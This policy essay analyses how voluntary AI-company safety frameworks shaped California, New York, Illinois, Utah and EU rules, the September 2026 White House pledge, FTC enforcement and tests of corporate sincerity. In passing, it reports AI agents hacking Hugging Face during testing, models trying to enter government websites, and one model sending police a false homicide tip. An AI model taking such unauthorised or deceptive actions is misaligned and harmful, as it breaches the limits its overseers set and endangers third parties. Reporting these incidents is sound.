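Both critics and defenders of safety frameworks can cite Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024. The company said it would not support the bill as it stood. It wanted the state to require developers to publish a protocol but not to "prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, the state would create no new regulator and would act before harm occurred only in a few cases, such as when a company failed to publish or follow its protocol or lied about it. Anthropic argued that companies were still learning what worked, and said applying its own policy to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

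Critics can see this as an attempt to turn a strict law into a duty to publish what companies were already publishing. But Anthropic also asked that a developer share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, even if a customer had misused the model. A company interested only in light rules would be unlikely to propose this.

Anthropic used its framework to argue for a state law, while business groups in the same legislative fight cited voluntary commitments to argue that none was needed. To show that companies could comply with such a law, Anthropic told legislators that it had applied its framework to two major launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company rich enough to train a covered model.

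Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said California should not count on Congress to act in time. It also warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

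Amodei wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Giving a timeframe is more useful than only calling the science immature, and by Anthropic's own estimate such rules might make sense as early as August 2026.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to regulating models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also rejected what had been OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security.

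Newsom came closer to what companies had told him when he wrote that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving". Five weeks earlier, Amodei had told him that such strategies were "in a state of rapid evolution". The idea was common enough at the time that Newsom could have taken it from many people, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of influence.

The governor also had reasons to veto the bill that were unrelated to voluntary commitments. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from his own party opposed it, as did the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and more than 130 startup founders. The letters show that opponents used the commitments as an argument, but not that the argument decided the outcome. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in response to the veto that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

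### SB 53 turns the promises into duties

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to advise on a new approach. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency and proposed outside evaluations and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around company practice. His office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

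SB 53 gave Anthropic most of the main changes it had requested to SB 1047:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide what their protocols contain | Partly; developers also had to take reasonable care | Yes |
| No new regulator | No; a division was dropped but a board remained | Yes |
| 15 days to report incidents | No; 72 hours | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
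| No customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | No | Yes |
| Shared liability if a weak protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No |

SB 53 omits only one of Anthropic's requests, liability, which would have exposed the company to the largest losses. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although in August 2024 it had called incentives stronger than transparency "essential". It may have preferred a modest law to none after the veto, but a company trying to weaken regulation would also have been pleased with the result. However, if Anthropic had dictated the terms, SB 53 would have included liability, so other opponents or the governor's likely objections probably kept it out.

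In a 2024 letter, business groups said they would support a California bill similar to the White House commitments. SB 53 was such a bill, yet four of the signatories objected to it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The groups could point to provisions that the commitments lacked, such as fines and whistleblower protections, and trade groups have to satisfy members who never signed any commitment. Still, their earlier offer looks more like a way to defeat SB 1047 than a plan they meant to pursue. OpenAI also asked California not to add requirements of its own.

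Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. The state's emergency office receives confidential summaries instead. Models can already do damage while they are still internal, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

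### Can a company break a rule it wrote?

Because SB 53 mainly holds companies to their own frameworks, its strength depends on what those frameworks promise. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher criticises the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stay in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments.

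If a state can fine a company for missing targets it set for itself, a lawyer would probably advise even a sincere company to put its ambitious targets outside its legally binding framework. As a result, SB 53 did not codify the promises for which Anthropic had received the most credit.

Enforcement is also difficult. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking ability. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act independently for long periods. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

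*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The fines are unlikely to make up for weak checks. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, less than half an hour's revenue would cover the maximum fine for a violation.

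### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. The first version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed the audit requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition, and the whistleblower protections were dropped too. Legislators also replaced the bill's criteria for which developers it covered with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

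Similarly, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now have to disclose only whether they used any.

Illinois departed from the earlier pattern in 2026 when it approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluations. The table compares the main duties in SB 315 with those in the other laws and in the European Union's Code of Practice, discussed below. Only the first duty in the table closely matches what company frameworks already provided.

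| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only as a summary |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Faster report if lives are in imminent danger | No | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No |
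| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |

SB 315 matters to the argument about framing because it shows that a state could start from the companies' template and still add the duty that companies had resisted elsewhere. It is not yet clear whether the audits will be any good. At a public debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, worried about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Both problems are real and give opponents a reason to ask for more time.

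### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union instead passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024, and then used a voluntary code to fill in the details. The Act's main requirements for the largest models are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, and protect it from cyberattacks. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how a company can meet these requirements, but a company that refuses to sign it must still comply with the Act.

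Companies had tried to narrow the Act while legislators were writing it. Google sought the Act's open-source exemption, and OpenAI told the European Commission in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself. But some of the strongest resistance came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of the most general models instead of stricter rules. France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied for lighter rules. According to CSIS, member governments were reluctant from the outset to impose duties on these developers.

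The Code's safety chapter follows company frameworks closely. Researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared it with several of them in 2025 and found a great deal of overlap, CSIS reports. It goes further than most American laws in three ways:

- It covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.
- It applies to more models. The Act's stricter duties begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 put three models above the California line and about fifteen more between the two.
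- It requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

The last requirement caused a heated argument. Industry said the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the drafting of the rules on reducing risk, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The two exceptions weaken the requirement, and a company that wants to avoid outside evaluation will be tempted to describe its new model as similar to its last one.

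Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Whether a company signed the Code had little to do with how firm its earlier promises were. Meta refused to sign despite its firm promise to halt development, while Mistral signed even though the Code requires a framework and it still had none. Mistral is based in France, so the Act applies to it whether or not it signs, and following the Code is probably the easiest way to demonstrate compliance. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter suggests that this chapter was less of a burden than the rest of the Code, as one would expect if it was based on what companies were already doing.

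### Money in elections

AI investors and executives have also tried to influence who writes the next laws. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee backed by more than $100 million that supports a national AI policy instead of separate state rules. That November, the committee chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is evidence of his own views and not necessarily of OpenAI's.

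Anthropic took the other side, announcing a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is stronger evidence of what Anthropic wants than an endorsement, which costs almost nothing, but it does not show Anthropic's motive. A company that already follows most of a proposed law might pay to have it imposed on competitors. Anthropic also announced the donation less than two weeks before it dropped its pledge to pause.

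### Utah and the White House

AI laws face obstacles other than companies. In 2026 Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed a Utah bill, HB 286, that resembled SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

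A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

The White House had its own reasons to oppose HB 286. It wanted one light national law and regarded state rules as a handicap in competition with China. It objected even though Anthropic had endorsed a California law with most of the same duties. Companies may also have encouraged the White House in private, and the letter doesn't rule that out, but the industry was at most partly responsible for the bill's failure.

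Fiefia opposed the White House and still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, including a law he wrote that lets people move their social media data to another service.

### Did companies set the ceiling?

SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the Code all build on the safety framework, a type of document that AI companies invented. Critics can argue that this let companies set a ceiling on regulation. Provisions that went beyond company practice were repeatedly dropped from bills, including shutdown powers, audits in California and New York, and a $10 million fine. Gallagher concludes that lawmakers gave the frameworks legal force but left their content and the checking of compliance to the companies.

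This is good evidence that industry opposition limited the laws, but weaker evidence that frameworks shaped how lawmakers saw the issue. Legislators kept proposing audits, shutdown powers and release bans, which they would probably not have done if frameworks had narrowed the options they considered. They also knew about licensing, which OpenAI had publicly advocated in 2023. They gave up the stricter options under pressure or because they expected a veto, and companies could have applied that pressure without publishing a framework.

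The list of risks is a likelier example of framing. American frontier bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI, and loss of control over it. Under these bills, an incident is catastrophic only if it causes at least 50 to 100 deaths or about $1 billion in damage. Company frameworks have a similar focus on extreme harm. Lawmakers could have chosen differently, since the European Code also covers threats to fundamental rights. But the states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on other subjects, so a narrow frontier law doesn't mean legislators have forgotten everyday harms. Legislators also did not copy the companies' list exactly. Many frameworks treat the automation of AI research as a separate risk, but the American bills do not.

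Governments also influenced companies. Biden's executive order introduced the computing threshold that most state bills adopted. Most developers published a framework only after governments asked for one in Seoul. CSIS describes the result as "coevolution", in which the same few companies, academics and campaign groups took part in one negotiation after another. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped write the European Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

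This history can also be read as showing that voluntary practice made a law possible. The best evidence is the order of events in California, where SB 1047, a bill that went far beyond company practice, failed in 2024, and a bill built on that practice passed a year later with the same sponsor and governor. Because of the frameworks, Wiener had a ready-made duty to write into law and a leading developer willing to say it was affordable. Without them, he might have had to choose between proposing another bill like SB 1047 and proposing nothing.

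The two readings can both be true. Frameworks probably made it easier to pass some law but harder to argue that it should require much more. Whether the public gained depends on what would otherwise have passed. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that, at least in California, the alternative in 2025 was more likely no law than a strict one. If company practice set a lasting limit on what laws require, later laws should stay close to SB 53. Illinois has already gone further than SB 53, and Utah's legislators are considering mandatory audits for the bill that Fiefia plans to reintroduce.

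## The White House pledge of September 2026 and the bills in Congress

At the White House on 29 September 2026, six AI companies made a new safety pledge called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the pledge set no deadlines or penalties. Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had asked the government for more that month. Critics called the pledge a poor substitute for a law, and Congress had not passed one by December. President Trump and the Speaker of the House already preferred voluntary promises, which explains the lack of a law better than the pledge does.

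### What the companies signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump signed too, and published the two pages on his social network. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

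| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which abilities are too dangerous, and what the company must do about them |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can overrule managers |
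| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | How much the auditor may see, and whether the public learns the results |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that staff fix problems | Whether the committee can stop a launch |

These layers address a weakness in the published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. The six signatories were all among the twelve companies graded. If they keep the pledge, they will have people whose job is to check whether safeguards work, and directors who can't easily claim they weren't informed. The clause on hacking also responds to the summer's agent incidents.

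But the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with lax controls could pass if they worked as planned. None of the four layers sets a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, or requires a company to stop training or hold back a release, although the Seoul commitments of 2024 had asked for both.

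The pledge also has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The pledge sets no deadline for appointing an auditor, so a company without one can say that it is still looking.

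On legislation, the companies wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they would carry out the controls whether or not a law required them. The wording is less definite about regulation than in 2023, when officials called the first White House commitments a bridge to regulation and the companies promised to keep them until regulation arrived.

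Microsoft and Amazon both have safety frameworks, but neither is among the six companies that signed the pledge. Microsoft sent representatives to the meeting, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that incomplete participation matters, though the public may regard the six signatories as the whole industry.

### What the signatories had asked for

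OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A few days later, Amodei proposed a deliberate slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

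Amodei warned that AI agents could become able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety.

The legal difficulty depends on what the companies discuss. American antitrust authorities have said that companies may share information about cybersecurity, and several experts thought existing law already allowed coordination to prevent a catastrophe. An agreement to slow down raises more difficulty, because competitors who agree to produce less look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver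 just to talk.

The pledge gave the two companies only part of what they had asked for. It includes outside assessment, but occasional visits by an auditor could satisfy that term, whereas Amodei had proposed embedding evaluators in the company. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but the text does not mention slowing down. Nothing in the pledge is mandatory, although mandatory rules were the point of OpenAI's request.

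Both companies accepted a voluntary document three weeks after calling for regulation, but that does not show that the calls were insincere. Neither company could make a president who opposed new rules propose them, and signing a weak pledge did not stop either from lobbying for a law afterwards. Signing did make their position less clear. After September, an opponent of regulation could point to their signatures beside the president's as evidence that the industry was handling the problem.

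### Competing readings of the pledge

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, rejected the pledge on the day of the signing, writing, "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster." Representative Yvette Clarke complained of another closed-door meeting and expected companies to break their promises in secret. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called earlier self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Shortly before the signing, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI developers need to make decisions in the public interest and that self-regulation is not enough to ensure they do.

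The best evidence that the pledge substituted for law comes from the politicians who welcomed it. Some members of Congress had responded to the summer's incidents with bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting and has great influence over which bills reach a vote, called for voluntary commitments instead. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

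So two men with the power to block a law treated voluntary action as the alternative to legislation, but they did not need the pledge to persuade them. Trump had resisted new safety rules before the companies signed anything, so the pledge is more likely to have resulted from his opposition than to have caused it. The pledge may have mattered more to undecided legislators, who could now tell voters that something had been done.

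The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the document a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but noted that it left other questions unanswered. The agreement to meet regularly supports this view, since companies can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the companies can also use that freedom to weaken the standard, as they have often done with their own frameworks.

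The pledge was also politically useful to the administration. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) noted that calls for tighter rules were growing. On the day of the pledge, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he compared the pledge to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such terms would suit a president who wanted to look active without slowing AI down. The companies' motives are therefore hard to infer from the text, because the White House had reason to keep it mild even if some of the companies wanted stricter terms.

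### The charge that companies want to burden rivals

The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had almost the opposite suspicion to Warren's. Speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption: "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." He thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Amodei had made his request only days earlier.

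The administration later took a similar line, calling a request from AI companies "moat-digging". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the same complaint as a competitor. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome. Cohere also scored lowest of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, so a law requiring better frameworks might cost it more than it would cost the leaders. He could still be right, because a rule can protect the public and also keep out small companies.

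Ferguson's argument applies much better to the requests for regulation and an exemption than to the pledge, which he had not yet seen. A voluntary pledge doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. It could burden smaller developers indirectly if large customers came to expect outside audits, or directly if Congress later turned it into law without exempting small firms. An agreed slowdown would protect the leaders only if companies outside the agreement couldn't catch up in the meantime.

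In August, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) quoted Ferguson as calling competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and reported his view that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. His remarks fit both the charge and Amodei's account. Leading companies in such a market have a strong commercial reason to want barriers to entry, but they also have more reason to fear, as Amodei says he does, that a competitor will undercut anyone who spends time on safety.

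### How the FTC could act on a broken promise

Although the pledge has no penalties, breaking it might still be illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and lawyers had already suggested that the Commission could use it against companies that broke the 2023 commitments. A deception case has three steps:

1. The company made a claim, either openly or by implication.
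2. The claim was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose to do.

The Commission has long used this reasoning on privacy. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. In 2019, the Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty after deciding that the company had broken the settlement. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company violates it.

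The Commission could use the statements in the pledge. The signatories said that each company was committed to the four layers, and that the layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The second statement helps show that the promise was material, because the companies expected customers to care about it.

The easiest case would involve a false statement of fact. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Commission could compare the claim with the company's records. A company that had not hired an auditor yet would be much harder to pursue, because it never said when it would. The Commission might have to show that, when it signed, the company did not intend to hire one. Words such as "robust" would also make a case harder, because a company can defend almost any control as robust.

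Like SB 53, this form of enforcement can also discourage companies from making good promises, because the Commission can easily check whether a company delivered a specific safeguard by a specific date.

Ferguson's Commission has shown interest in false claims but not in supervising AI generally. He said in August that its AI cases focused on marketing that promised more than the product delivered. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that he told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of the technology. A draft policy of 1 July focuses on whether companies mislead users about their chatbots' political leanings. Still, according to Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026), it covers implied promises as well as stated ones, and the same principle could apply to safety.

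The Commission began investigating AI companies in the summer, before the pledge, and confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after the signing. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the inquiry concerned risks to consumers and that the Commission had not said whether it had found any violation.

Two weeks later the Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the subpoenas also covered some marketing materials, and that the Commission reportedly planned to seek testimony from top executives. Investigators would need marketing materials to compare a company's claims with its conduct, so the subpoenas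 are consistent with a deception case. They are not an attempt to enforce the pledge, which was two weeks old and had no deadline.

Whether the Commission would ever enforce the pledge depends partly on politics. Ferguson is on the White House's new AI task force, and the president, whose policy he follows, signed the pledge himself. A case against a signatory would amount to an official finding that self-policing had failed.

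### The FRONTIER Act and state duties

A national law's effect on state laws was a major issue in Congress. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) included a clause that would override duties imposed by state law. A November revision replaced this clause with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws remain in force.

The change matters most for states that require more than companies already do. Illinois requires outside evaluations of advanced models, while California and New York leave them optional. A national law that overrode state rules without requiring evaluations would cancel the Illinois requirement and stop other states from copying it. Illinois could keep its requirement under floor preemption.

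Companies may want a national law to override state duties for two reasons. A single rule would be simpler to follow than California's and New York's different deadlines for reporting incidents, and it might be weaker than the strictest state law. A company that wanted only the convenience could support a national law as strict as the strictest state's. If the bill left stricter state laws in place, companies seeking weaker rules would lose most of their interest in it.

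The FTC, like Congress, could displace state law. It argued in its July draft that federal regulation could override conflicting state requirements, and singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The argument covers only state rules that conflict with federal ones, so it would not by itself remove a duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic also drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Gold (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, that the company, long seen as the developer that promoted safety, was on the defensive.

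The draft is evidence against the simplest version of the argument about heading off regulation. A company that signed the pledge purely to make a law unnecessary would have no reason to work on one at about the same time. The draft was also consistent with Anthropic's earlier support for SB 53 and its funding of a campaign group that backs AI safeguards.

Yet the backlash shows that asking for a law doesn't prove sincerity either, because a company that writes a bill can choose which law it asks for. The most important provisions in such a bill are the thresholds that decide which developers it covers and the limits it places on the government.

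A high threshold, based on computing power or revenue, would exempt small companies and apply mainly to Anthropic and its largest competitors. That would weaken the accusation that Anthropic wanted to keep newcomers out. A low threshold would also cover companies such as Cohere, which have fewer staff to test models and write reports. But if a bill covers only the most powerful models and those models already have safeguards, it may add nothing to what the leading companies do.

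Limits on the government are harder to judge, because a company might want them whether it honestly feared clumsy rules or wanted to remain the judge of its own models. Anthropic had asked for some in its first letter on SB 1047. By October 2026, the argument that the science was too immature for more prescriptive rules had become weaker for Anthropic in particular, because Amodei's own timeframe for such rules had begun.

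Ferguson's and Warren's suspicions about the draft conflict, because a bill weak enough to be an empty substitute for regulation could hardly protect Anthropic from competitors. But a bill could be strict about duties that Anthropic already performed and weak about everything else, much like the exception that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues.

### Did the pledge ease the pressure?

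The economic model of self-regulation helps explain why companies might offer a modest pledge at a moment of great alarm. In the earlier illustration, people could spend 30 on a campaign to win a mandate for 8 units of restraint, each worth 10 to them. Suppose a president hostile to the law reduces its chance of passing to 25%. A campaign is then worth only 20 on average, less than it costs, so people don't campaign even if the firm offers nothing.

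Now suppose that a summer of hacking by AI agents convinces people that each unit is worth 20. The average value of a campaign rises to 40, so the firm has to offer something. Two units, a quarter of what the law would have required, are enough. The September pledge fits this pattern, in which a firm responds to frightening incidents with a small promise even though a law is unlikely. The pledge fits equally well with the explanation that the White House wanted a ceremony before an election.

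There is little sign that the pledge eased concern about AI in the weeks that followed. The FTC sent its subpoenas in mid-October, a day after eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that it had violated consumer protection laws. An AP-NORC poll that CBS News cited at the time found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stayed under human control. Verasight had found in June that the public already doubted the companies' motives.

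A single poll can't show whether opinion changed, though. Researchers would need to have asked the same question before and after 29 September, and even then other news would have made the pledge's effect hard to isolate. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Such incidents could have kept demand for a law high even if the pledge alone would have reduced it.

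The November elections gave Democrats majorities in Congress, but they are a poor test of the pledge. People vote on prices, immigration and the president, and many had probably never heard of the four layers. The result matters more for future legislation, because from January Johnson will no longer decide which bills the House considers, and Warren and Clarke's party will control the committees that write them.

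By December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any comparable law. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the new Congress, a Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents on its own, but a law will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override his veto.

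## How to tell a strategic pledge from a sincere one

An action is evidence of a company's sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would be less likely to take it. Signing a White House pledge or endorsing a mild law is weak evidence, because companies with very different aims could do either. Withholding a finished model is better evidence, but OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another company. Regulators may not need to know a company's motives, since outside reviews and penalties can push it to keep its promises whatever its reasons.

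### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals a company's motive because a company without that motive would find it too expensive. The act has to cost more than its political benefit is worth, so that only a company that also wants the safety would pay for it. If a law would cost a company $100 million, for example, spending $20 million on safety doesn't show that the company is sincere, because it has reason to spend that much just to avoid the law.

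CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a related definition: statements or acts for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. It describes four kinds, all of which AI developers can use:

- Tying hands: the company makes a public commitment, so that breaking it would damage its reputation. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was of this kind.
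- Sunk costs: the company pays at the start, for example by building facilities to test its models.
- Instalment costs: the company commits itself to paying later, for example by letting outsiders go on verifying its systems.
- Reducible costs: the company pays at the start but may recover the money, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

Recurring spending on safety is probably the best guide to motive, because the company has to choose to pay again each year and outsiders can notice when it stops. Building a test laboratory is weaker evidence, since the company can still ignore the results. A company with no interest in safety might also pay to make its models easier to interpret, because such models may sell better. The consequences of breaking a public commitment depend on who notices and cares, and Anthropic evidently decided that it could accept them.

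Audiences can also misread a developer's signals. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "beneficence signaling" for the many ways developers express good intentions to one another, users and regulators. Legislators may think a framework is addressed to them when the company wrote it mainly to recruit researchers. CSET adds that companies and governments may judge costs differently. A month's delay may look trivial to an official but serious to a developer whose competitors release new models every few weeks.

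### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far an act should change an observer's mind. In its odds form:

odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × (chance that a sincere company does it ÷ chance that a strategic company does it)

Here, a strategic company is one that makes promises only for their political benefit. The probabilities below are invented, and the observer starts by assuming a 50% chance that the company is strategic.

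| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a law like its own framework | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Withholds a finished product without legal compulsion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| Does both, if the two are independent | 0.28 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 85% |

In the example, withholding a product is strong evidence that a company is sincere, because 40% of sincere companies do it and only 10% of strategic ones do. Not withholding one is much weaker evidence that a company is strategic. It lowers the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 40%, since 60% of sincere companies and 90% of strategic ones don't withhold a product.

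The 85% is based on the assumption that sincere and strategic companies are each no more likely to endorse the law if they have withheld a product. If every company that withholds a product also endorses the law, the endorsement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

Holding back a product is weaker evidence of sincerity after an accident, because even a strategic company may do it to avoid lawsuits. If a sincere company then has a 60% chance of holding back and a strategic one has a 40% chance, doing so raises the probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

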